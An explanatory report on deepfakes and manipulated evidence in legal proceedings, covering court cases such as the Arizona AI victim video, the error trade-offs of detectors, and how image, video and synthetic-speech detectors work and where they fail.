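# Neural detection of deepfakes and manipulated evidence in legal proceedings

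## What is challenged in court and what a detector reports

A deepfake is a video, audio recording, image or text that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) and presents as a genuine record. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) traces the word to November 2017, when a Reddit user published fabricated intimate material made with AI face-swapping. The AI system that makes or alters the content is a generator. A detector is a separate model trained to score how likely an item is to be synthetic or altered. Courts now handle disputes in which one party offers a recording, the other calls it fake, and either may submit a detector's score.

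Forged evidence is much older than AI. Courts had to respond to fake double-exposed photographs as early as the 1860s, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, pointed out in a talk that Starling Lab summarised in *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026). The British judiciary takes a similar view in its guidance to judges, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quoted: courts "have always had to handle forgeries". What has changed is how little money and skill a convincing forgery now takes. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, note that anyone with a computer and internet access can use the technology at little or no cost. (Maura Grossman is a research professor of computer science who also teaches law; Paul Grimm is a retired US federal judge.)

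### Kinds of manipulation

A face swap replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the pose and expression of the original footage, so it falsifies who was there. In the early method, an algorithm called an encoder compresses pictures of both people into the features their faces share, and a separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from the compressed images. The forger then feeds the first person's compressed images into the second person's decoder, which Grossman and Grimm call the "wrong" decoder. The result is a face with the second person's features and the first person's expression.

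Reenactment keeps the person's identity but falsifies what they did. *Why Fake?* (2026) defines it as transferring motion and expression from a "driving" performance to the target. Lip-syncing is narrower. It generates mouth movements to fit a new soundtrack, so genuine footage of someone speaking can be altered to show them saying something they never said.

A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In suburban Maryland, a viral recording appeared to capture a high school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. He received death threats, and angry parents and teachers forced him onto administrative leave, while he insisted through his union representative that the voice was not his. Months later, Grossman and Grimm report, investigators traced the email that had spread the recording to a server connected with the school's athletic director, and forensic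 experts found traces of AI generation in the audio. Cloning also undermines forensic voice comparison, in which an examiner compares a questioned recording with known samples to assess whether the same person is speaking. A good clone can produce strong support for "same speaker" even though the speech is synthetic. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a study of how practising voice examiners handle cloned speech, therefore treats the origin of the speech as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

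Newer generators can produce a whole scene from a written description, without any original footage. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. Other forgeries are local edits, in which most of the picture is real but the forger has removed an object, replaced a background or used a model to add a crack or a stain. Even a small edit can decide a case. A dispute over a damaged parcel, for example, may depend on a few square centimetres of the photograph.

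Finally, there are fabricated messages and documents, such as receipts, invoices, letters and screenshots of conversations that never took place. Many of these need no AI. Someone with ordinary editing software can change the date on an invoice, and the results of such low-tech editing are known as "cheap fakes" or "shallow fakes". The court must decide whether a cheap fake is authentic, just as it must with a deepfake, but a detector trained to recognize only the traces of AI generators may well score it as genuine.

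The manipulations that researchers study most differ from those that courts see. Liu and colleagues reviewed 826 papers and found definitions of "deepfake" in 659 of them. About 95% of those definitions involved transferring one identity onto another, and only 6% covered complete synthesis. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) observe that everyday civil disputes are more often about objects than faces. They cite reports of customers who allegedly sent sellers AI-altered pictures of rotten or broken goods to get refunds. Excellent results on face swaps do not show that a detector works on a photograph of spoiled fruit. Gazis and colleagues attribute many failures in practice to treating detection as one uniform problem.

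### Acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence

Grossman and Grimm distinguish acknowledged from unacknowledged AI-generated evidence, a distinction that American courts' own guidance has since adopted. Evidence is acknowledged when nobody disputes that an AI system produced or altered it. Typical examples are an accident reconstruction video and an openly disclosed enhancement of a blurred photograph. Evidence is unacknowledged when the party offering it (the proponent) says it is an authentic record and the party challenging it (the opponent) says AI fabricated it. The National Center for State Courts, in *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, puts "alleged" in front of the second term, which is sensible because a genuine recording falls into this category as soon as someone claims AI fabricated it.

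A sentencing in Arizona shows that AI video can cause problems in court even when its use is disclosed. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother forgave his killer. She had written the script herself, and no jury saw the video, according to Gault in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026). The video presented the likeness as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". The judge said "I loved that AI" and imposed a sentence of 10.5 years, although the prosecution had asked for nine, according to *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) on the news blog Bot Mutiny.

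On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing. The state had argued that the video clearly credited the sister, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). The court found that the video wrongly presented the sister's imagined statements as if they came directly from the victim, and that disclosure did not cure this, according to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026). It did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video. A detector would not have helped here, because everyone already knew where the video came from.

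Detectors matter for the other category. Tan and colleagues mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video purporting to show a real witness and imposed sanctions for submitting it. Most of what follows concerns such disputes.

### The two errors a court can make

A court ruling on disputed evidence can err by accepting a fake or by rejecting a genuine record. Measures against one error tend to produce more of the other, and people judging unaided are prone to both. Tan and colleagues showed 136 lay people 20 photographs each, half real and half AI-generated, of the kind submitted in consumer and insurance disputes. The participants rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and accepted 34.6% of the fakes. They rejected 51.3% of the real receipts but only 31.2% of the real pictures of damaged electronics, and they accepted fake electronics pictures more often than fake receipts.

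These figures may not hold in a courtroom, because the participants saw small images they could not enlarge, knew that some were synthetic, and had no witness to question or other evidence to compare. Still, their slowest answers were less accurate than their fastest, which suggests that looking carefully is not enough.

Because convincing fakes exist, people can gain an advantage by calling genuine evidence fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It requires no software or skill, only a public that has heard of deepfakes. *Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) describes *Huang v. Tesla*, in which a party challenged video evidence by raising the vague possibility of a deepfake, and a California state court rejected the challenge. Grossman told Runyon that she expected courts to encounter the liar's dividend before deepfakes themselves.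 Pfefferkorn's reading of the cases a year later supports that prediction so far. Few deepfakes have surfaced in US federal courts, but parties have tried the "deepfake defense" without support, and judges have rejected it.

Demanding some support for a claim of fakery is a reasonable answer to the bluff, but it makes things harder for people who are telling the truth, such as the Maryland principal, who at first could offer only a denial. Someone in his position needs a forensic examination to support that denial. Yet the National Center for State Courts warns in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that if every disputed voicemail, video or screenshot required one, courts could slow drastically and parties who cannot afford experts would suffer. Much of the appeal of automatic detectors comes from this problem, because they are quick and cheap and produce a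 number.

### How a detector arrives at its number

A detector is a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes. Its developers collect a large set of files and label each one genuine or fake. The model gives each file a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Training software compares the score with the label, slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to bring the score closer to the label, and repeats this over the whole set many times. The model learns whatever patterns separate the two groups, without developers having to specify them. Its score for a new file reflects how closely that file resembles the genuine or fake files used in training. Some detectors also mark which region of an image or which seconds of a recording look altered, or name the type of forgery.

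A score becomes a verdict only when someone chooses a threshold and calls everything at or above it fake. Tan and colleagues used 0.5 when they tested three purpose-built image detectors. That threshold is common but only a convention, and choosing a different one changes the errors. A false positive is a genuine item that the detector labels fake, and a false negative is a fake item that it labels genuine. The table gives invented results for a detector that has scored 100 genuine and 100 fake files.

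| Threshold | False positives (of 100 genuine files) | False negatives (of 100 fake files) | Correct calls (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 4 | 166 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 176 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 30 | 166 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 60 | 139 |

The same detector is used in every row. Raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the number of genuine files wrongly flagged as fake from 30 to four, but lets 26 more fakes through. Accuracy is 83% at both thresholds, so a litigant who wants to know how often the detector makes each kind of error cannot learn it from accuracy alone.

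Researchers use two summary measures to compare detectors. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. In the table, that threshold is 0.5 and the EER is 12%. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 100 fake files with each of the 100 genuine ones gives 10,000 pairs. If the scores lie evenly between the thresholds shown, the fake scores higher in about 9,300 of them, so the AUC is about 0.93. Both measures are useful for ranking detectors, but they do not give the error rates at the threshold an examiner used, and they describe the test files, which may have little in common with the file in dispute.

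General-purpose AI models not built as detectors can show the same trade-off in an extreme form. Tan and colleagues tested four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro (both since superseded), on their full set of 1,400 images. The models made no false positives in 800 judgements of real photographs, but they missed most of the fakes from the better generators and caught an average of 5.9% from the hardest one. There was therefore good reason to trust a model when it called a picture synthetic, but its judgement that a picture was real was very weak evidence.

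Which error is worse depends on who offers the item. If the prosecution plays a cloned confession, a false negative helps to convict an innocent person, and a false positive can do the same when the defence plays a genuine alibi video, so no single threshold suits both cases. A score of 0.9 also does not mean a 90% probability that the file is fake. Expressing a score as strength of evidence takes a further step, usually calculating a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score is if the file is fake with how probable it is if the file is genuine.

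### Three legal questions

Suppose a prosecutor offers a threatening voicemail and the defendant says it is a clone. The court must first ask whether the voicemail is authentic, meaning that it is what the prosecutor says it is. In the United States this bar is fairly low. According to Runyon, the party offering an item needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it more likely than not genuine, and testimony from a witness who knows the speaker's voice may be enough. But a good clone can fool an honest witness. Authenticity also depends on more than whether AI made the recording. A real voicemail from someone other than the claimed caller would not be authentic, even though a detector would correctly find no trace of AI.

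If the defence then calls an expert who ran the voicemail through a detector, the court has to ask whether the expert's method is reliable. That depends on whether anyone has tested the tool on recordings like this one, how often it errs, and how the expert used it. Grossman thought in 2025 that courts could not yet "count on the reliability of the automated tools". A court can exclude the detector's result and still admit the voicemail, or admit both.

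After evidence is admitted, the jury, or a judge sitting alone, must still decide how much weight to give it. Jurors may hear the voicemail and the expert, then give more credence to phone company records showing that no such call took place.

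## How image and video detectors work

Most video detectors are image detectors that score a clip one frame at a time. If the disputed item is a 30-second phone video in which a man appears to threaten his neighbour, the software reduces it to a single number in several steps. Some of these steps can determine the result before a neural network scores any frames.

### From a clip to one score

The first step is to choose which frames to score, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and scoring all of them wastes computing time. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2022) and *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) both sampled 32 frames per video. A 30-second video at 30 frames a second has 900 frames, so sampling 32 skips more than 96% of them.

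A second model then finds the face in each sampled frame. The software aligns the face, crops it with a small margin and shrinks it to a fixed size (224 by 224 pixels in the tests by Yermakov and colleagues). It discards everything outside the crop, so a knife that a forger had added to the man's hand would not affect the score.

The detector's network turns each crop into features, a list of numbers that summarise its textures, edges and shapes. A final layer converts the features into a score between 0 and 1. When a frame contains several faces, Shiohara and Yamasaki keep the highest score. The last step combines the frame scores, most often as a plain average. *Face2Parts* (2026) gives the formula, which for a clip of T frames comes to

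P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

where p₁ is the score of the first frame, p₂ the score of the second, and so on.

Averaging the frame scores can miss a short forgery. Suppose the forger altered only six of the 32 sampled frames, and the detector gives those six a score of 0.95 and the rest 0.05. The clip scores 0.22, far below the usual threshold of 0.5, even though the detector scored every forged frame correctly. Using the highest frame score would catch this forgery, but one blurred frame could then cause a genuine clip to be flagged as fake. *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six rules for scoring a clip: a random frame, the mean, the maximum, the minimum, the median and the variance. No rule was best for every detector. One detector, RINE, had an AUC of 0.686 with the variance and 0.802 with the minimum.

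Li and colleagues also built a test in which only 20% of the frames in each fake clip were forged. FTCN, a detector that analyses frames jointly, fell from an AUC of 0.889 to 0.512, which is close to guessing. The best of the 16 detectors in that test reached 0.772. This weakness matters in court because someone who wants to change one sentence of a recorded interview needs to alter only a few seconds.

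The software also needs a rule for clips in which it finds no face. Shiohara and Yamasaki give such clips a score of 0.5. *FaceForensics++* (2019), an early and influential dataset of manipulated faces, counted a failed face search as "fake" in its public benchmark. Anyone who receives a score of exactly 0.5, or a bare verdict of "fake", should therefore ask whether the software found a face.

### Classifiers for face crops

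*FaceForensics++* trained several convolutional networks on 1,000 genuine videos and forgeries of each one made with four methods, two that swap faces and two that transfer expressions. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns, and its later layers combine those patterns into larger ones. The most accurate network tested was XceptionNet, which had already been trained to classify everyday photographs. *FaceForensics++* replaced its final layer and continued training it on genuine and forged faces.

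Social networks compress uploaded videos, so the researchers tested each method at three levels of compression. The table gives the share of single images that each method and a group of human viewers classified correctly.

| | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, face crop | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 82.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
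| Hand-designed features, face crop | 97.6% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Human viewers | 68.7% | 66.6% | 58.7% |

The 204 viewers were mostly computer science students who saw each image for two to six seconds, so a patient examiner might do better. Cropping to the face raised detection accuracy by 17 percentage points on uncompressed images, which explains why nearly every later face detector does it. Compression discards the fine detail that contains most traces of forgery.

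For a harder test, the researchers collected 1,000 more images, resized and recompressed them in undisclosed ways, and did not reveal which were fake. XceptionNet classified 70.1% of all the images correctly but only 52.4% of the genuine ones, labeling nearly half of those as fake. A video that has passed through several messaging apps resembles these images more than the uncompressed originals.

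A classifier of this kind outputs a score for each frame without an explanation. *FaceForensics++* is still the standard training set for face detectors, and its peculiarities have influenced many later models.

### Blending boundaries

One of those peculiarities is the seam around a pasted face. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) divides a typical face forgery into three stages: finding the face, synthesising a new one, and blending the new face into the original picture. Generators differ mostly in the second stage, while the third is common to many of them. For each pixel, the blending step computes

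I = M × F + (1 − M) × B

where F is the new face, B is the original background, and M is a mask that runs from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. The two sources differ slightly in noise, colour and sharpness, and the difference shows where the mask changes. The Face X-ray method outputs a map of that boundary as well as a verdict.

Shiohara and Yamasaki train a detector to find seams without using any forged faces. They copy a genuine photograph, slightly change the colour or sharpness of one copy, and resize and shift the copy that will supply the face. They then draw a mask around the face, distort and blur its edge, and blend the two copies. The resulting "self-blended image" shows the same person in the same pose but has a seam. A network trained only on genuine faces and these composites reached an AUC of 0.996 on uncompressed *FaceForensics++* videos.

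Newer detectors appear to rely on seams even when nobody designed them to. Yermakov and colleagues took detectors trained on *FaceForensics++*, and never on self-blended images, and tested how well they separated self-blended images from genuine ones. The best had an average AUC of 0.976. The researchers then trained a model with self-blended images labelled "genuine", so that it learned not to treat a seam as a sign of forgery. Its average AUC on 15 collections of deepfakes dropped from 0.893 to 0.828. Seams had therefore contributed a good deal to detection, though the model evidently used other cues too, since 0.828 is well above chance.

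This reliance can produce false positives. In another experiment, Yermakov and colleagues brightened the face in genuine videos by 10% and left a sharp edge around it. They used no AI model to make the edit, yet a leading detector separated the brightened videos from the others with an AUC above 0.96. When the researchers blurred the edge, they had to brighten the face by about 60% to get a similar result. Lightening a dark face so that viewers can recognise it might therefore make a genuine recording look forged to a detector.

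The opposite failure occurs when a forgery has no seam. Yermakov and colleagues tested six face detectors on Diff2Lip, which pastes a generated mouth region back into the frame, and on LivePortrait, which animates a face without an explicit paste. The detectors' average AUC was 0.898 on Diff2Lip and 0.609 on LivePortrait. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector had an AUC of only 0.691 on fully generated faces.

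### Traces left by upsampling

Whole-image generation leaves other traces. A generator usually starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages. Each enlargement, called upsampling, fills in missing pixels, and doing this by a fixed rule leaves a faint repeating pattern. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) found that these patterns can still be measured after engineers have removed them from the visible picture.

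The measurement uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes, such as those across a clear sky, and high frequencies to fine detail, such as hair. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes an early detector by Durall and colleagues that takes the transform of an image, condenses it into a curve showing how strong each frequency is, and passes the curve to a classifier. In genuine photographs the curve falls fairly smoothly towards the high frequencies, but upsampling distorts it.

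Durall and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Most image generators since then are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Many do this on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. According to *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026), this expansion introduces traces similar to those of GANs.

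A frequency detector usually gives one score for the whole picture. The traces it looks for depend on the generator's design. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis* reports that more elaborate upsampling weakened the traces of one GAN, and *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites a study in which a small change to the upsampling layer removed them. Detectors that apply a fixed rule are affected most. NPR, for example, compares neighbouring pixels in two-by-two blocks, and *EviDet* (2026) notes that it performs worse when a generator enlarges its images differently. Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.922 for NPR on still images and 0.554 on video frames, where motion blur and video compression also interfere.

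Ordinary processing does not always erase the traces of AI generation. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an abnormal rise at the highest frequencies in genuine photographs that had been passed through the decoder of a diffusion model. The rise was still visible after the images were saved as JPEG files at quality 60, a fairly strong compression. However, the result concerns only one decoder, and a visible rise in the spectrum does not establish that a detector would classify a single disputed photograph correctly.

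### Movement, lips and pulse

Even when each frame of a fake video looks convincing, the frames may not fit together. Some detectors therefore process a short sequence of frames as one block, with time as a third dimension, to detect flicker or unnatural movement. Others focus on the mouth. LipForensics uses a network that was first trained to read lips, and related methods check whether the lip movements match the sound. For example, the lips should meet for a "b" or a "p". These detectors score each sequence, which can show when in a clip the suspicious movement occurs.

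Video detectors can also mistake silence for forgery. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on genuine recordings of conversations. They compared four-second windows in which a person spoke with windows in which the same person was silent. If speech made no difference, the silent window would get the higher fake score half the time. With RealForensics, which analyses the mouth region, the silent window scored higher in about 88% of comparisons on one set of recordings.

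All 16 detectors showed the effect on a set of YouTube conversations, although it was generally weaker in detectors that score frames separately. Even after the researchers reset each detector's threshold for that material, they typically flagged 7.4% of silent windows and 2.8% of speaking ones. Genuine footage of a suspect who sits quietly through a long police interview is more likely to be wrongly flagged than footage of one who talks.

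Cascone and colleagues trace detectors' reliance on still lips as a sign of forgery to the *FaceForensics++* dataset, where several of the forgery methods reduce mouth movement and few of the genuine videos show a still mouth. A forger could exploit this reliance by adding lip movement. When the researchers animated the lips of fake videos, one detector caught 93.5% of those with still lips but 50.3% of those with exaggerated movement. A second detector's rate fell from 72.3% to 29.0%.

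Some detectors look for physiological signals, which seem harder to fake because they come from the body. Early methods examined blinking or compared the shape of the two pupils, but generators have since improved on both. Another approach measures the pulse from the very slight changes in skin colour that a camera can record with each heartbeat. Compression easily obscures these changes. A face swap can also retain the pulse of the person in the original footage, so finding a heartbeat does not prove that the face is genuine.

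### Models of one person

A detector can learn how a particular person behaves. In 2019 Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues built models of this kind for several American politicians. Using genuine footage, they measured facial expressions and head movements, such as a raised eyebrow or a tilt of the head, and calculated how strongly each movement correlated with every other. They then used a classifier trained only on the genuine person to test whether a new clip fitted the pattern.

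This method does not depend on traces left by a generator. When a face swap puts a politician's face on an impersonator, the mannerisms are still the impersonator's. The method works much less well on a lip-sync forgery built on genuine footage, which keeps most of the real person's movements. People also move differently when they read a speech than when they answer questions, so the reference footage must resemble the disputed clip. Hours of suitable footage exist for a head of state, but rarely for a party to a custody case.

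### Features from large pretrained models

The methods above start from an idea about which traces forgeries leave, while another approach starts from a general image model and uses training data to determine which traces matter. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, to match hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions, which gave it features that describe many aspects of an image. To build the detector UniFD, researchers left CLIP unchanged, ran genuine and generated images through it, and fitted a simple classifier to the resulting features. Other developers also adjust a small part of the large model. Yermakov and colleagues, for example, changed about 106,000 of their model's 316 million adjustable values.

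The large model has already learned about images in general, so the developer fits few new values and the detector is less likely to memorise the quirks of one generator. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* describes the unchanged models as remarkably robust, whereas detectors that depend on high-frequency traces lose much of their accuracy when those frequencies are filtered out. In Li and colleagues' tests on still images from 20 generators, UniFD reached an AUC of 0.937, and RINE, which also uses CLIP, reached 0.988.

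Of the 12 image detectors compared, UniFD had the highest AUC on video frames, but it was only 0.718. Using a pretrained model does not guarantee better evidence, because some of the face detectors that Yermakov and colleagues found to be sensitive to seams use features from CLIP, a pretrained model. Detectors usually output a single score, and even the developer may not know which property of the picture produced it.

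### Reconstruction error

The detector DIRE uses a diffusion model to test an image. It works backwards from the image to the noise from which a diffusion model might have produced it, then has the model generate a new image from that noise. The difference between the two images is called the reconstruction error. A diffusion model should reproduce diffusion-generated images more easily than genuine ones, and *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that genuine images typically show larger errors. A classifier turns the pattern of errors into a score.

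DIRE performs poorly outside its original setting. Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.695 on still images and 0.477 on video frames, slightly worse than guessing. The test depends on how closely the examiner's diffusion model resembles the forger's, and a GAN or a conventional editing program may leave no useful difference. DIRE is also slow. A version that Li and colleagues adapted to video took more than 16 seconds, compared with about 0.004 seconds for the fastest detector.

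### Mapping an edited region

In a photograph of a damaged parcel, the question may be whether somebody added the tear, and one score for the whole picture does not answer it. TruFor, which Fabrizio Guillaro and colleagues published in 2023, maps the regions that look altered. Its developers trained a network on genuine photographs so that patches with the same camera model and the same processing history yield similar noise patterns. An inserted region usually has a different history, so its learned "fingerprint" clashes with the rest of the picture. (This is distinct from the physical noise of an individual camera's sensor, which examiners compare by other means.)

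TruFor combines the fingerprint with the visible image to produce a map of suspected edits, an overall score, and a second map showing where the first is unreliable. An examiner can compare the marked region with what the parties dispute. A mark on a disputed tear bears on the case, while a mark on a patch of empty wall may be a false alarm. Strong compression and resizing weaken the fingerprint. An image generated in one piece may contain no foreign region to find.

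AI editing tools can make it harder to map which part of a photograph was changed. When someone uses a diffusion model to replace part of a photograph (inpainting), the whole photograph often passes through the model's compression and decoding steps. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) put genuine images through those two steps without editing them and reproduced 97.3% of the change it had measured in the background of inpainted images. Detectors that respond to this change can correctly identify that a picture has been through an AI model without showing where the edit is. If the forger pastes the original pixels back around the edited region, the picture becomes harder to detect. A photograph can also carry the trace even if nobody changed what it shows.

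### Detectors that give reasons

A multimodal language model accepts pictures as well as text, so a user can ask it whether a photograph is fake and why. Systems such as FakeShield, SIDA and LEGION adapt these models to forensic work. They learn from images whose flaws people have marked or described, and produce a written explanation and sometimes a map of the suspect areas. A lawyer can understand a sentence about a misshapen ear more easily than a score of 0.83, but the sentence is useful only if the ear is misshapen and forgery caused the flaw.

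*Look Before You Judge* (Chen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' explanations with flaws that annotators had recorded in the TriDF benchmark. The table shows their results for three commercial models, all since superseded.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Recorded flaws that it mentioned | Flaws it named that were not on record | Explanations with at least one such flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
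| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 42.1% | 55.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 27.1% | 69.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.4% | 39.9% | 72.4% | 99.8% |

More than half of the flaws each model named were not in the annotations, though some of these may have been real, since annotators can overlook flaws. A model may write about unnatural shadows because texts about deepfakes often mention them, whatever the image shows. An expert who relies on such an explanation should be able to point to each flaw it names in the image.

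Chen and colleagues improved the model's verdicts and explanations by using software to find the regions where its attention depends on fine detail, then asking it about each region separately before asking for a verdict. With this method, the share of correct verdicts from InternVL-3.5-8B, a small open model, rose from 41.8% to 54.6%. The share of its explanations that contained an unsupported flaw fell from 100% to 78.8%.

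### Scenes without a face

Several of these methods need a person in view, so they cannot assess a generated video of, say, an unoccupied warehouse on fire. They include face-crop classifiers, detectors of face-blending seams, and lip, pulse and single-person models. The methods that can cover such a scene are frequency analysis, whole-frame classifiers on pretrained features, reconstruction error, multimodal language models, and video detectors trained on general scenes.

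Detectors trained on face forgeries rarely work well on generated scenes, and the reverse is also true. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the face detector FTCN had an AUC of 0.953 on one collection of face forgeries but 0.644 on GenVideo, a collection of generated scenes of all kinds. D3, a general-purpose detector, had an AUC of 0.944 on GenVideo but 0.490 on the face collection Celeb-DF v2. The researchers supplied only cropped faces from the face collections, which may have put D3 at a disadvantage. An examiner who runs the wrong type of detector on a clip still gets a score and cannot tell from it that the detector was unsuitable.

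Some of this gap comes from the training data and can be closed. Li and colleagues retrained 12 image detectors on frames from both face forgeries and generated scenes, and trained a second model to combine their six rules for summarising frame scores. RINE then reached 0.966 on one face collection and 0.938 on GenVideo. But the retrained version did poorly on brief forgeries, with an AUC of 0.461 in the test with 20% forged frames.

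### Accuracy on familiar data

Detectors do best when the test files come from the same collection as the training files. The first five rows show results from Yermakov and colleagues, who fine-tuned one large pretrained vision model separately on each of five face collections and tested each version on other videos from the same collection. The last row shows the best GenVideo result among the detectors that Li and colleagues retrained, partly on GenVideo's own training videos.

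| Test set | Content | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| *FaceForensics++* | Face swaps and reenactments | 0.969 |
| Celeb-DF++ | Face swaps, reenactments and talking faces | 0.953 |
| FFIW | Forged faces, often in scenes with several people | 0.994 |
| DeepSpeak v1 | Deepfakes of people speaking | 0.999 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | Newer deepfakes of people speaking | 0.996 |
| GenVideo | Generated scenes of all kinds | 0.963 |

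For still images, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.999 on the benchmark AIGCDetectBench. The detector's developers keep updating it, so it is unclear how closely its training data resembled the benchmark images.

Detectors may not achieve such near-perfect results on other material. The model that scored 0.996 on DeepSpeak v2 averaged only 0.676 on the other collections. A court should therefore treat figures like those in the table as an upper limit for a disputed file of unknown origin.

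## How detectors of synthetic speech work

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, considers audio alone a harder case than video because the detector has no lip movements to compare with the words. If a defendant says that a threatening voicemail is a clone, the detector has only the waveform, which a phone network has usually compressed.

### How software clones a voice

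Text-to-speech software first works out how to say the written words, reading "£1.99" as "one pound ninety nine", for example. An acoustic model then predicts how the sentence should sound, and a waveform generator turns the prediction into audio. In many systems the prediction is a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The newest systems predict a string of codes, much as a chatbot predicts words, and a neural codec (a network that compresses and rebuilds sound) converts the codes into a waveform. To clone a voice, the user adds a sample of the target's speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) say in *ASVspoof 5* that a few seconds can be enough.

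Voice conversion starts from a recording of someone other than the target. One part of the software extracts the words, and another generates them in the target's voice. The software often copies the length of each sound and shifts the pitch, so the result can keep the original speaker's timing.

Some errors in synthetic speech are audible, such as a mispronounced surname or an accent that changes mid-sentence. They are weak evidence alone, since people also stumble over names. King writes that all synthetic waveforms contain telltale traces, audible or not, and that current detectors mostly look for these low-level traces. But genuine speech can pick up similar traces. Some internet calls pass through a neural codec, which can leave them, and Wang and colleagues warn that AI noise removal may do the same. A detector could therefore flag a real conversation because of the app used for the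 call.

### From waveform to score

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. Speech detectors commonly use 16,000 per second, so a four-second clip has 64,000.

Many detectors first convert the waveform into a spectrogram. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, applies a Fourier transform to each and arranges the results in time order. A classifier, often a convolutional network like those used for images, then looks for patterns in the spectrogram. A mel spectrogram spaces its frequencies roughly as human hearing does and merges the high ones into broad bands, which may hide fine traces of synthesis. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing the mel spectrogram with a constant-Q transform, which spaces the frequencies differently, improved performance by 37% on average with everything else unchanged.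 Engineers designed such features for genuine speech, and King thinks they probably remain useful because they are not fitted to any particular kind of fake.

Other networks take the raw waveform as input. RawNet2 passes it through 20 filters that each let through one band of frequencies, and later layers summarise the result over time. AASIST, published in 2022, begins with a similar encoder. It then treats frequency bands and moments in time as points in a graph and calculates how strongly the features at each point should influence the others. It can therefore combine an oddity in one frequency band with another half a second later. A final layer produces the score.

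The most accurate detectors now build on large speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, which learned from unlabelled recordings by predicting short hidden stretches of human speech from the surrounding sound. XLS-R is a multilingual model of the same family. To make a detector, researchers attach a classifier such as AASIST and usually train both parts further on genuine and fake speech. This resembles how CLIP is used for images, but training such a large model in full makes it more likely to memorise the fakes in its training data.

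Some developers try to avoid that by training the detector to draw a tight boundary around genuine speech and treat everything outside it as suspect. Genuine speech from a hoarse speaker on a bad line might then fall outside the boundary too. Many leading systems also average the scores of several detectors.

In the ASVspoof challenges, a high score means that the speech is probably *genuine*, the opposite of the usual convention for images. An expert's report should state whether a high score indicates genuine or fake material.

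### The ASVspoof challenges

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions that began in order to protect voice-login systems from fake speech. The organisers supply recordings, teams return a score for each one, and the organisers compare the scores with the correct answers. The table draws on King's history of the series and on work by Wang and colleagues.

| Edition | Test material | Teams | Main result |
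|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion | 16 | Near-perfect on known generators, very poor on an unseen text-to-speech system |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings | 49 | Flaws in the data made the task trivial in some cases |
| 2019 | Text-to-speech, voice conversion and replay | 63 | The best entry combined several detectors |
| 2021 | Adds telephone transmission and compression | 54 | Deepfake detectors did poorly on unseen methods |
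| ASVspoof 5 | Varied home recordings, new generators, attacks on detectors | 53 | Best EER 8.61% with the supplied training data, 2.59% with outside data |

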